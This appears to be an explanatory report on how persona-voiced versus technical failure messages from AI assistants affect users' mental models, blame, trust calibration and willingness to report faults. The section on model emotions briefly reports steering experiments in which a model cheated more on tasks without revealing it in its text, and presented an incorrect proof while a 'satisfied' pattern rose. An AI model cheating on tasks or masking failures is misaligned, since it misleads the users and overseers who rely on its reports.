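# How persona-voiced failure messages shape user trust in AI assistants

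## What a persona-voiced failure message is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT often fail to do what a user asks. The request may be beyond the system's abilities or break a rule, the service may be down, or the answer may be wrong. The company behind the assistant usually has some choice in how the failure message is worded. If the server is overloaded and the user has to wait ten minutes, the message could be "The server is overloaded. Please try again in ten minutes" or "I'm worn out today. Come back later?"

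The line about the server is a *technical failure message*, which presents the failure as a state of the system or a rule of its operator. The line about being worn out is a *persona-voiced failure message*, which presents the failure as a character's feeling, mood or wish. A persona is the fictional character that designers write for an assistant, sometimes with an age, a job and a backstory. Users cannot see the servers, so they rely mostly on the message to work out what went wrong, whether waiting will help and whether to report the problem.

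### Four kinds of failure

A *limit* is something the system cannot do, regardless of who asks or how often. A *refusal* is a reply that declines a request because the system lacks the ability or knowledge, or because a rule forbids an answer. An *outage* is a period when the service is unavailable or degraded for reasons unrelated to the request. An *error* is a wrong result that the assistant presents as correct. These kinds overlap somewhat, since an assistant often refuses requests that run into a limit. The pairs below are invented.

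| Failure | Technical wording | Persona-voiced wording |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | "This assistant cannot open video files." | "Video makes me dizzy, I'd rather not." |
| Refusal | "The operator's rules exclude advice on drug doses." | "I don't feel comfortable talking about doses." |
| Outage | "The service is down for maintenance until 14:00." | "I'm having a lie-down. Wake me at two." |
| Error | "The total was wrong because it left out row 12." | "Oh no, I got muddled. I'm so embarrassed!" |

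Some of these persona-voiced lines do more harm than others when users take them literally. A user who believes the line about lying down will expect the tiredness to pass and come back later, which is the right thing to do in an outage. A user who believes the line about dizziness may also come back later, but will fail again because the limit will still be there. The line about discomfort hides the fact that a company wrote a rule.

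Whether users take such lines at face value is an empirical question. People often joke about machines without believing the joke. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported higher error rates than normal on ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Schenck (2026) covered the news in *Is ChatGPT down for you?* under the line "Not a good day to be an AI." Presumably few readers concluded that ChatGPT was unhappy. But that was a journalist writing about the system, and users may respond differently to a first-person line from the assistant itself.

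Real assistants have produced both voices. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) draws on 395 outputs from news, research and social media that somebody had described as human-like or harmful. In one, Microsoft's Bing Chat explains a refusal by saying "that's against my rules", and in another it ends the conversation with "I don't want to talk to you anymore." The collection favours striking cases, so it doesn't show how common either voice is.

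### Five features of a message

A fuller version of the tired assistant's message might be "Sorry, I'm worn out, there are so many people here today. Try me again after lunch." It contains an apology, the first person, a stated emotion or mood, a stated cause (crowding) and a next step. Researchers and writers can vary each of these separately. Without the mood, the message becomes "Sorry, I can't reply just now because too many people are using the service. Try again after lunch." This version is still friendly and in the first person, but it claims no feeling and gives the technical cause. A message can therefore be friendly without claiming a mood, although people easily confuse the two.

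OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes much the same distinction. In one example, a user feels a bit sad and asks how the assistant is doing. OpenAI rejects a reply in which cosmic rays "have been flipping my bits lately", with the comment "Pretending to have feelings". It also rejects a flat statement that a language model has no feelings, as neither natural nor empathetic. The approved reply is "I'm chugging along as always", followed by sympathy and an offer to talk. This reply is warm without claiming a mood, though the example is small talk and involves no failure.

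However, the first person is not quite neutral. DeVrio and colleagues distinguish 19 kinds of wording that can make a system seem human, with separate categories for self-reference, emotion, self-assessment and rule-following. An apology can fit several categories because readers may take "sorry" as remorse, an acceptance of responsibility, or mere politeness. Even "I'm just a language model!" is included, because it suggests that the system can assess itself. The researchers labeled examples generously and did not measure readers' reactions, so the taxonomy shows where an effect might arise but not how large it would be.

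In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) define *anthropomorphism* as attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. They call putting human-like cues into a product *anthropomorphic design*. They add that emotional or first-person wording does not establish that anyone is there to feel the emotion. A persona-voiced message is therefore anthropomorphic design, which may or may not produce anthropomorphism in a given reader.

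### Four outcomes and how researchers measure them

A *mental model* is a user's working idea of what a system is, what it can do and why it fails. According to *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), users' mental models of generative AI include assumptions about the limits of the system's knowledge and how it is likely to go wrong. These models change with expertise. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises 2025 work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, who found that people with a computing background or long practice read a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on, whereas novices read it as the AI's own act and found it uncanny.

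Researchers study users' mental models by interviewing them, asking them what the system will do next, or looking for evidence in real conversations. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) searched chat logs for requests that only make sense if the user has misunderstood the tool, and found at least one possible misconception in 450 of 754 conversations. A language model had preselected candidates for that set, so the 60 per cent figure can't be generalised to all users. Researchers who rely on logs also have to guess what the user believed.

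*Blame attribution* is the user's judgment of who or what caused a failure and who should answer for it. An experimenter can ask for separate ratings of the assistant, the company and the user, or code what people write in their own words. Separate ratings matter because a user may think the assistant caused the fault and still hold the company responsible. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, users' own theories about the system shaped whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves. Users can blame the same three parties when a chatbot breaks down, although manipulation is different from failure.

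*Trust calibration* is how closely a user's trust or reliance matches the system's actual reliability. Trust is an attitude, which researchers mostly measure by asking users, while *reliance* is acting on the system's output, which researchers can observe. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that trust and reliance can differ, since a person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

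The choice of measure matters. Suppose an assistant gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and two users, Ana and Ben, each accept seven. Ana rechecks anything that seems odd and accepts six right answers and one wrong one. Ben accepts answers without regard to content, so on average his seven will include 4.9 right answers (7 × 0.7) and 2.1 wrong ones.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
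| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Sound decisions in all | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Ana and Ben both accept 70 per cent of the answers from a system that is right 70 per cent of the time. A researcher who compared only those totals would judge both perfectly calibrated. But unlike Ana, Ben accepts wrong answers about as readily as right ones. If a failure message made Ana respond to answers as Ben does, her acceptance rate would still be 70 per cent.

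Stricter experiments also record the user's own answer before the advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses that answer to distinguish four outcomes. Users who start out right and then receive wrong advice either keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance). Users who start out wrong and then receive right advice either switch (correct AI reliance) or keep their answer (incorrect self-reliance). Without the initial answer, researchers can't tell whether a user followed the advice or already agreed with it. Raees and Papangelis found a sequential procedure in 20 of their 22 experiments. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also describes a cruder test of whether person and system together decide better than the person alone.

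*Willingness to report* is a user's readiness to tell the operator about a failure, through a thumbs-down button, a form or a complaint. In a survey for *Constraining Participation* (2024), 78 per cent of 524 respondents, most of them young men, agreed that they were confident in their ability to evaluate systems such as ChatGPT and submit feedback, but confident users do not necessarily file reports. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced users tended to abandon a conversation that went wrong, some because they did not know they could give feedback and some because ChatGPT had never asked for it. Counting actual reports is therefore a better measure than asking users, though more difficult, and it can test the effect of a message's wording only if every participant can see the same way to report.

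### Design advice for and against the character's voice

Google's *Create a persona*, a guide for developers of voice applications, advises developers to plan a persona because users will project one onto the application anyway. A familiar character also gives users a mental model, so people who have dealt with a bank teller know roughly what to ask a banking application with a teller persona. Google adds that consistency builds trust. By that reasoning, a sudden line of server jargon is a flaw because it drops the persona when the customer needs help.

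In *How human should a chatbot be?*, an article for IBM, Stryker writes that users will probe a bot until it breaks, so a bot with a persona needs an error message that is "an expression of that persona", with plenty of variants to avoid repetition. The suggestion comes from Clara deSoto of the chatbot company reply.ai. The article also quotes Dennis Mortensen of x.ai, who once thought it good design to mimic people and their faults but, after reading countless dialogues, now wants the agent to "act like a piece of software". IBM's Carbon Design System is closer to Mortensen's view, advising that bots should not try to seem like real humans and should offer some recourse when they cannot answer.

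Siemens' *Handling errors* begins with factories, where a worker with a stalled machine has no time for charm. It recommends that the chatbot state at once that it cannot do the task, explain why, and direct the user to a solution. Siemens considers a bare apology quick but lacking in empathy and unhelpful about what to do next. Google's *Set the right tone* compares two messages for the same outage. It advises against "Is the server running? Better go catch it :D" and recommends stating that the server is temporarily unavailable and suggesting that the user try again in a few minutes. Google reasons that frustrated people are in no mood for jokes and that jokes work poorly across countries. Canva's *Crafting error messages* is less strict, allowing humour and "cute" words in small amounts.

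The sharpest disagreement is over whether to apologize and whether to explain the cause. Google's *Apologies* discourages both "sorry" and excuses, and asks the persona to take responsibility for an unmet request even when the cause is outside its control. But if the persona takes the blame for a server failure, the user may not learn that the server failed, which Siemens' explanation would have told them. All of this is practitioners' judgment, unsupported by experimental results. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) even treats it as settled that error handling corrects mental models and calibrates trust, though an experiment would be needed to show this.

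### How close a study comes to the question

No known experiment shows users of a present-day assistant the same failure described once as a mood and once as a technical state, and then measures all four outcomes. Most studies vary one feature. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 responses each. The refusals read "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly the same, and some added a reason, such as conflicting information. The study varied how often the AI refused and what reason it gave, if any, but no version expressed a mood.

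*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) uses messages that come slightly closer to expressing emotion. A chatbot gets a reservation time wrong and opens its correction with a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation about time zones, or concern for the confusion the mistake may have caused. The last version acknowledges the customer's feelings, but the chatbot doesn't claim a mood of its own.

Evidence on persona-voiced failure messages therefore needs grading by its distance from the comparison of interest:

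- A *direct test* presents the same failure in a present-day assistant, once as a character's feeling or wish and once as a technical state or rule, and measures at least one of the four outcomes.
- A *test of one feature* varies the first person, stated emotion, apology, stated cause or next step in an assistant's message. Its result may not carry over to the whole package, because features can displace one another: "I'm worn out" adds a mood and removes the technical cause in the same stroke.
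- An *analogy* comes from robots, such as Sony's AIBO robot dog, or from older computers. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025), for instance, a few participants felt uncomfortable about reporting a robot's errors directly. They were dealing with a physical machine, and the same reluctance may or may not arise in front of a chat window.

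## What theories of attribution and social response predict

People look for causes mainly when an outcome is both bad and unexpected. Weiner (2018), a psychologist who reviewed some sixty years of research on how people explain events, gives the example of a driver who wonders about the cause only when the car won't start. A failed request to an assistant often meets both conditions, and the failure message supplies a cause before the user has begun to look for one. Attribution theory predicts what users will do with that cause, and theories of social response address whether they also react to the assistant as they would to a person.

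### Locus, stability and control

*An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (Weiner, 1985) classifies causes of success and failure along three dimensions. *Locus* is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person. *Stability* is whether it lasts. *Controllability* is whether someone could have changed it by choice. Poor aptitude for maths is an internal, stable and uncontrollable cause of a failed exam, whereas not bothering to revise is internal and controllable.

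The third dimension exists partly because the first two could not separate mood, fatigue and temporary effort, which are all internal and unstable. In 1972 Rosenbaum pointed out that people can decide to try harder but can't usually decide to be less tired. "I'm worn out today" therefore names a cause that is internal, temporary and outside the speaker's control.

People who blame a failure on a stable cause expect to fail again, while those who blame it on a temporary one may not. Weiner calls this the expectancy principle. He cites a 1984 study by Folkes of product failures, in which buyers who blamed a bad company wanted their money back, while those who blamed a bad shipment preferred to exchange the product.

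People tend to be angry at someone who fails them if the cause was controllable, and sympathetic if it was not. In a survey by Averill, 59 per cent of the episodes that angry people described involved an act they considered voluntary and unjustified, and another 28 per cent involved an accident that someone might have avoided. People who invent excuses therefore mention a flat tyre rather than a decision to stay in and watch television, and Weiner reports that children as young as five understand this tactic. A failure message that mentions tiredness is the same kind of excuse, because it attributes the failure to something uncontrollable.

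These links are fairly well established between people. Reisenzein (2014) notes that 39 studies with nearly 8,000 participants mostly supported one part of the theory, in which controllability leads to anger or pity, which then affects willingness to help. Weiner cautions that the expected emotion doesn't always follow. People may also judge software differently.

### What each wording implies

Applying the scheme to an assistant first requires deciding who the actor is. An overloaded server is external to the character who claims to be tired but internal to the company, which could have bought more capacity. Weiner similarly notes that a student with noisy roommates cannot control the noise, although the roommates can. A persona-voiced message presents the character as the actor and leaves out the company.

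| Message | Cause as presented | Try again? | Whom to blame? | Worth reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm worn out today." | Inside the character, passing, not willed | Yes, later | Hardly anyone | No, it will pass |
| "I'd rather not." | Inside the character, perhaps passing, willed | Yes, with some persuasion | The character | Perhaps, out of annoyance |
| "This assistant cannot open video files." | Inside the system, lasting, not willed by it | No | The company, if anyone | As a request for a new feature |
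| "The server is overloaded." | Outside the character, passing | Yes, later | The company, for too little capacity | If it keeps happening |
| "The operator's rules exclude this." | Outside the character, lasting, willed by the company | No | The company | As a complaint about the rule |

The first two rows are both persona-voiced, but the theory predicts sympathy for one and anger at the other. A study comparing "character" with "technical" wording could therefore find either reaction, depending on whether its character is tired or unwilling.

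Repetition may also change how users classify the cause of a failure. Weiner stresses that people classify the same cause differently, and that effort can look like a passing state or a fixed trait. An assistant that claims to be worn out every afternoon may start to seem lazy. People often see laziness as both lasting and controllable, and that combination makes them angrier than a single lapse does.

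The predictions about reporting are the least certain. Curren and Folkes (1987), in *Attributional influences on consumers' desires to communicate about products*, found that all three dimensions influenced whether consumers wanted to complain to a firm. Casado Díaz and Más Ruíz (2002), in *The consumer's reaction to delays in service*, found that anger was one route from cause to complaint among airline passengers. Stability could work in either direction, because a lasting fault gives users a good reason to report it but may also make reporting seem pointless. A mood gives the user no one to be angry at and nothing to repair, so it should discourage reports more than any other explanation in the table. This hardly matters in a large outage, which the operator probably knows about already, but it matters more if the mood line appears for a fault that the operator hasn't noticed.

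### An illustration: should the user try again?

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a retry succeeds with probability 0.8 if the cause of the failure is temporary, such as an overload, and 0.05 if it is a standing limit. If *p* is the probability the user assigns to a temporary cause, the predicted chance of success is 0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). Before reading any message, the user considers the two causes equally likely, so *p* is 0.5 and the predicted chance is about 0.43.

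The user then reads a mood message, which is three times as likely under a passing cause as under a standing one. By Bayes' rule, even odds become three to one, so *p* rises to 0.75. A message that names a limit is nine times as likely under a standing cause, so from the same even odds *p* falls to 0.1. The table also includes a message that names the overload, which is nine times as likely under a passing cause.

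| Message | Probability that the cause is passing | Predicted success of a retry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Mood | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Names a limit | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Names an overload | 0.90 | 0.73 |

If the cause is a limit, the mood message badly misleads its reader, who expects a 0.61 probability of success when the true figure is 0.05. If the cause is an overload, the true figure is 0.8, so the same estimate is a little low but sound enough to act on. Technical wording helps only if it names the right cause. A user who reads that the assistant "cannot do this" during an overload, perhaps because a developer used one stock sentence for every fault, expects a probability of only 0.13.

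A user who wrongly expects a retry to work is also easier to correct than one who wrongly expects it to fail. If the cause is a limit and the first retry fails, the mood reader's estimate should drop from 0.61 to 0.34, and after a second failure to 0.14, about where the reader of the limit message began. She has wasted two attempts but now has roughly the right idea. The user who wrongly believes in a limit may never retry, so he never learns that he was wrong. However, if the mood line reappears with each failure and the mood reader counts it as new evidence every time, her estimate is still 0.46 after two failed retries.

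The factor of three stands for how literally users take the mood message. If they treat it as decoration, the factor is one, and they learn no more from the message than from silence.

### Computers as social actors

*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) argues that people automatically apply social rules to computers and other media, even when they think it unreasonable to do so. For instance, people are polite to a computer that asks about its own performance. Reeves and Nass attribute this to evolution, because for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person. People can override the response by reasoning, but doing so takes effort, and they tend not to do it when tired or distracted. On this view, a user may know that software has no moods and still be lenient with an assistant that says it is tired.

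Reeves and Nass also tell a story about a congressional hearing on television violence, where the entertainer Shari Lewis appeared with her puppet Lamb Chop. After the puppet made a statement, a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with it, as if the puppet were a separate witness. A company speaks through a persona much as Lewis spoke through Lamb Chop, so users may likewise blame the persona for a failure as if it were separate from the company.

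Researchers have disagreed about why people respond this way. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, describe three explanations, and each gives a different prediction for failure messages:

- If people sincerely believe the computer is human (*anthropomorphism*, in a narrower sense than this report's), they should take the tiredness literally.
- If they treat the computer as a stand-in for its programmer (the *proxy* explanation), they should see past the character and blame the company.
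- If they react to human-like cues on autopilot (*mindlessness*), they may respond kindly in the moment but deny, when asked, that they believed a word of it.

Johnson and Gardner favour mindlessness as the explanation for why people respond socially to computers. Participants in earlier experiments insisted that they would never treat a computer socially, although they had just done so, and people behaved differently when they thought they were interacting with a programmer. If this explanation is right, a questionnaire about beliefs could miss an effect that shows up in behaviour.

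It also predicts, oddly, that experienced users should respond more socially than novices, because they pay less attention to a routine task. An earlier experiment by Johnson and colleagues on flattery by computers found this, but Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro found the opposite with nonsensical replies from ChatGPT. Perhaps such replies make experienced users pay more attention in a way that flattery doesn't. A mood line in a failure message might or might not draw their attention in this way.

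Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (2025) that role-play lets users credit a chatbot with abilities it lacks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, by contrast, proposed treating chatbot talk as role-play to counter anthropomorphism. The 2025 paper compares the chatbot to an entomology teacher and amateur clarinettist who bluffs through a course on the history of music. His students know he plays and his answers sound confident, so together they create the impression of an expertise he doesn't have. The paper offers no experimental evidence, but its argument suggests that a playful tone may not protect users from forming a false mental model of the system.

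### Dennett's stances and the perception of minds

The philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do. People take the *physical stance* when they predict from the machine's actual physical condition, the *design stance* when they assume that its parts will work and predict from its program, and the *intentional stance* when they credit it with information and goals and ask what move would be rational. Only the intentional stance is practical against a good chess program.

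Dennett expects people to drop the intentional stance when a system breaks down. If a computer doesn't respond to typing because it is unplugged, its goals don't explain the failure. "The server is overloaded" helps the user switch to a mechanical explanation, while "I'm worn out" keeps the user thinking about the character. Dennett observes that when people mispredict someone, they first suppose that he didn't hear or didn't know something. A user who thinks this way about an assistant may rephrase the request or plead with it, and neither helps when a server is overloaded.

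Limits and rule-based refusals differ from malfunctions because nothing has broken. A system without a video decoder, for example, is working as built. The design stance suits these failures best, and a message that names the missing function or the rule gives the user the information about the system's design that this stance requires.

Dennett treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy, to be judged by how well it predicts behavior. Using it doesn't commit anyone to the existence of real beliefs or desires inside the machine, so he wouldn't object to the mood line merely because computers have no moods. The line helps users predict what the system will do when the failure is due to an overload, but not when it is due to a limit.

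Research on *mind perception*, the attribution of mental capacities to others, divides those capacities into two groups. Freire and colleagues describe them as *agency*, which includes planning, self-control and moral action, and *experience*, which includes feeling, pain and hunger. "I'm worn out" suggests experience, while "I'd rather not" suggests both experience and agency. Since blame presupposes some self-control, users should blame the assistant more for the second message. Weiner's theory leads to the same prediction through different reasoning.

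### Forgiveness or disappointment

*Expectancy violation* theory, from communication research, gives reason to doubt that users will judge a tired character leniently, as the theories so far suggest. Behaviour that breaks people's expectations attracts their attention, and they judge it more strongly than if they had expected it. If an assistant chats like a capable colleague, users may expect a colleague's competence, and its failure will disappoint them more than a failure by a plain search box.

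The social-actors theory doesn't settle how a persona will affect trust after a failure, because social responses can be harsh. Johnson and Gardner assigned 60 students to work alone, in a team of people, or in a team that included a computer. Experienced users in the mixed team rated the computer's information lower than other experienced users did and moved their own answers away from it. Johnson and Gardner relate this to the "black sheep" effect, in which people judge a poor member of their own group more severely than an outsider. They may be right, but a theory that counts both warmth and hostility as social responses is hard to refute unless it predicts which one will occur.

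The two predictions may concern different moments. A persona raises expectations with every reply before a failure, whereas the mood message comes afterwards and may even lower expectations for the rest of the day. Separating these effects would take four groups, combining either a persona or a plain assistant before the failure with either a mood or a technical message when it happens. If raised expectations dominate, users of the persona should be more disappointed whichever message they read. If the excuse earns sympathy, users' reactions should depend on the message. An experiment with only two groups, one with a persona throughout and one with plain wording throughout, would measure only the combined effect and could find no difference because the two effects cancelled out.

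### Could a stated mood be true?

Recent research gives some reason to think that emotional language from an assistant is more than decoration. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, recorded the network's internal activity on those stories, and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion. They then strengthened single patterns, a technique called steering. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern for a set of activities raised the model's preference for them by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, a rating system used in chess. The "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303.

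Sofroniew and colleagues call these states *functional emotions*, meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion. They stress that this does not imply subjective experience. If the model wrote "I'm frustrated" while a frustration pattern was shaping its output, the sentence would have some basis in fact.

"I'm worn out today" has much less support. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the network's activity. The activity patterns follow whatever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, which may be the user's or a fictional character's. The model can recover an earlier emotion by looking back over the conversation, but this is very different from tiredness that builds up over a day of serving other people. They presume that models also represent concepts such as fatigue, but they did not study this, and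 they note that assistants rarely express such states outside role-play.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) doubt that even "emotion" is the right word. They argue that an emotion reorganises processing, as when fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions for as long as it lasts. They say the patterns in Claude change its output but not the structure of its computation. They distinguish emotions from moods, which last longer, so a claim to a mood should need even stronger evidence. They don't rule out emotions in a future system, because they think a group of people can have an emotion without sharing a body.

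Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the patterns may track situations that people describe in emotional words, rather than emotions themselves. The "desperation" pattern, for example, might track having few options left. As support, Peiris cites Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which a "paranoia" pattern and a "perfectionist" pattern both made the model more careful, though only paranoia is an emotion. The perfectionist pattern came from Chen and colleagues' (2025) method for isolating personality traits. Peiris proposes experiments to decide between the two readings but has not run them.

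Whichever reading is right, a model's wording is poor evidence of its internal state. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model cheated more often on tasks, but its text showed no desperation. It also cheated more when they suppressed calm, this time with capital letters and broken-off sentences in its text. In one Mythos test, the "satisfied" pattern rose as the model presented an incorrect proof.

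Even an accurate report of a model's internal state would not explain an outage. If the servers are full, the request may never reach the model, and then there is no activity in which a mood could occur. Somebody wrote the message about being tired in advance, and other software displays it. If the model does run, but slowly, the queue would be just as long whatever the model's internal state.

A rule-based refusal needs more careful analysis because the model itself may produce it, and an emotion pattern could be active, or even contribute, when it does. But a system that follows its rules would still refuse if the "discomfort" faded, whereas it would have no reason to refuse if the company removed the rule and nothing else forbade the answer. At most, the emotional state is a step in how the refusal comes about, so waiting for the assistant to feel more comfortable would not get the user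 an answer.

A stated feeling could come closest to the truth when the failure is an error, since steering changed how often the model cheated. "I got muddled" might then refer to something real, but the user couldn't check it and would still need to know which spreadsheet row was missing.

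## Experiments on human-like wording and trust calibration

Several experiments have varied how human an assistant sounds and measured trust or reliance. In most, the assistant answers the question, so they are only indirect evidence about failure messages, and none gives the assistant a mood. The studies from 2022 to 2024 used scripted chatbots or answers from early systems, so their results reflect reactions to the technology of that time.

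### Stated trust

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a chatbot calling itself "I". In the study, 2,165 American adults asked an imitation chatbot 20 preset questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Its replies began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and appeared either as text alone or as text read aloud by a synthetic voice. Participants rated each reply's accuracy, the risk if it was wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated how human-like and trustworthy the system was.

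On average, "I" had no effect on any of these ratings, but its effect varied by topic. People rated replies with "I" as more accurate and less risky for medication, but less accurate and riskier for careers. Assuming the usual coding of the two versions as +1 and −1, "I" raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 11 per cent for medication and lowered them by about 8 per cent for careers. The spoken voice made the system seem more human-like and raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 22 per cent, but did not change ratings of its overall trustworthiness.

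The p-values for these accuracy effects, all below 0.001, are probably too small. The standard errors for pronoun and voice in the accuracy analysis are about a seventh of those in the risk analysis, although the same people gave both ratings. If they were as large as in the risk analysis, the effect of voice would still be clear, but the effect of "I" on careers would be borderline.

Cohn and colleagues suggest that participants may have ignored the repeated opening, whereas the voice continued through the whole reply. A failure message written in character is more like the voice, because the persona shapes the whole message. Still, the experiment doesn't support the broad claim in *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a framework for designers, that "I" and emotive language make a system's output seem more credible and less risky. The framework cites Cohn and colleagues, among others, for this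 claim, but their chatbot used no emotive language.

Stronger human-like cues did not directly raise trust either. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot's eight versions combined a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name David or a bot number, and a friendly or machine-like tone. On a seven-point scale of perceived human-likeness, the friendly tone added 0.29 points, the photo 0.20 and the name almost nothing. But the eight versions did not differ reliably in *cognitive trust* (confidence in the adviser's competence) or *affective trust* (a sense of its warmth and goodwill).

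People who perceived the chatbot as more human-like trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Reani and colleagues infer that the tone makes the chatbot seem human, which in turn produces trust. However, they randomised the design and not the perception, so someone who likes chatbots may give high marks on both questionnaires whatever the design. Cohn and colleagues found a similar correlation, but their scale of human-likeness includes an item on competence, which overlaps with trust.

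The lack of a direct effect doesn't rule out an indirect one through perceived human-likeness, because the expected effect is tiny. Even if the association between perceived human-likeness and affective trust were entirely causal, a 0.29-point rise in the former would raise the latter by only about 0.12 points (0.29 × 0.40), or a tenth of a standard deviation. An experiment with roughly 630 people per tone would fail to detect an effect of that size more than half the time.

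Reani and colleagues also report that human-likeness lowers perceived risk by raising cognitive trust, especially among people who say they know little about finance. That effect is one path in a statistical model, and overall, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like rated its recommendation as slightly riskier (a correlation of 0.10). Participants only filled in questionnaires, so the study cannot show whether anyone would have followed the advice.

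Some recent evidence favours a warmer style. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions between 115 people and chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and cognitive empathy (understanding what another person feels) predicted both trust and perceived human-likeness, while competence predicted trust but not human-likeness. Affective empathy (sharing the feeling) is closer to a claimed mood, but Kadambi and colleagues do not list it among the factors that predicted every outcome. The effects were larger for personal topics such as relationship advice, so a persona's mood may matter more in a companion app than in a spreadsheet tool.

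Human-like descriptions of an AI product seem to make little difference to whether people trust it. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between fictional AI products in eight pairs, such as two tutoring apps. In each pair, one description used human-like terms, such as "knows" or "decides", and the other avoided them. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the technical one 2,441 times, a difference consistent with chance.

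People tended to prefer the human-like wording for recommender systems and personal assistants, but the technical wording for drones in the first of two studies. They had to pick one product from each pair, and some said they had chosen the lesser of two evils, so the choices don't show how much they trusted either product. Inie and colleagues varied descriptions rather than a system's own voice, so the closest parallel is a status page that describes the assistant as "resting".

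### Reliance on hedged answers

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), a study of chatbots that adopt the speech of a user's social group, measures reliance by asking participants and by recording whether they accept the chatbot's suggestion. Self-reports and behaviour can differ widely. In an experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants said they had used the AI's linked sources for 64 to 72 per cent of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31 to 35 per cent. Some may have read only the titles of the sources.

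Kim and colleagues gave 404 American crowd workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Everyone could search the internet. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which were right for four questions and wrong for four. One of these three groups saw answers without hedges. In another, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and in the third, half opened with an impersonal one ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

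| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedge | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, impersonal hedge | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI, first-person hedge | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Participants accepted 67 per cent of the AI's wrong answers when it did not hedge and 52 per cent when it hedged in the first person. Their acceptance of right answers hardly changed, so their trust became better calibrated rather than just lower. The group without AI still did best, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

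People agreed with the system less after a first-person hedge than after an impersonal one, which counts against the view that a first-person voice always inflates trust. The first-person hedge also did not make the system seem more human-like. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first person amplifies the message it carries. If so, "I'm not sure" would be a stronger warning, but "I'm certain" might be a stronger reassurance and increase over-reliance.

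The evidence that first-person hedges warn users better than impersonal ones is weaker. The first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges in both agreement and accuracy, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. They did differ in stated willingness to use the system, which was 2.91 out of 5 with the first-person hedge, 3.36 with the impersonal hedge and 3.25 with none. The first-person hedge had the lowest rating but the highest accuracy of the three, so a company that tracked only this rating would have rejected it.

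Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to check. The first-person group reported searching the internet for 34 per cent of the hedged answers and 23 per cent of the others. They also caught 44 per cent of the wrong answers that had no hedge, while the group that saw no hedges caught 33 per cent. Hedges on some answers may therefore have made the first-person group more careful with the rest. A failure message could similarly affect how people treat later answers.

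Extra caution is less useful when a system is more reliable. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, a randomly placed hedge improves accuracy only if the system is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues chose questions so that Copilot would be right on half of them, but current assistants do much better on most everyday questions.

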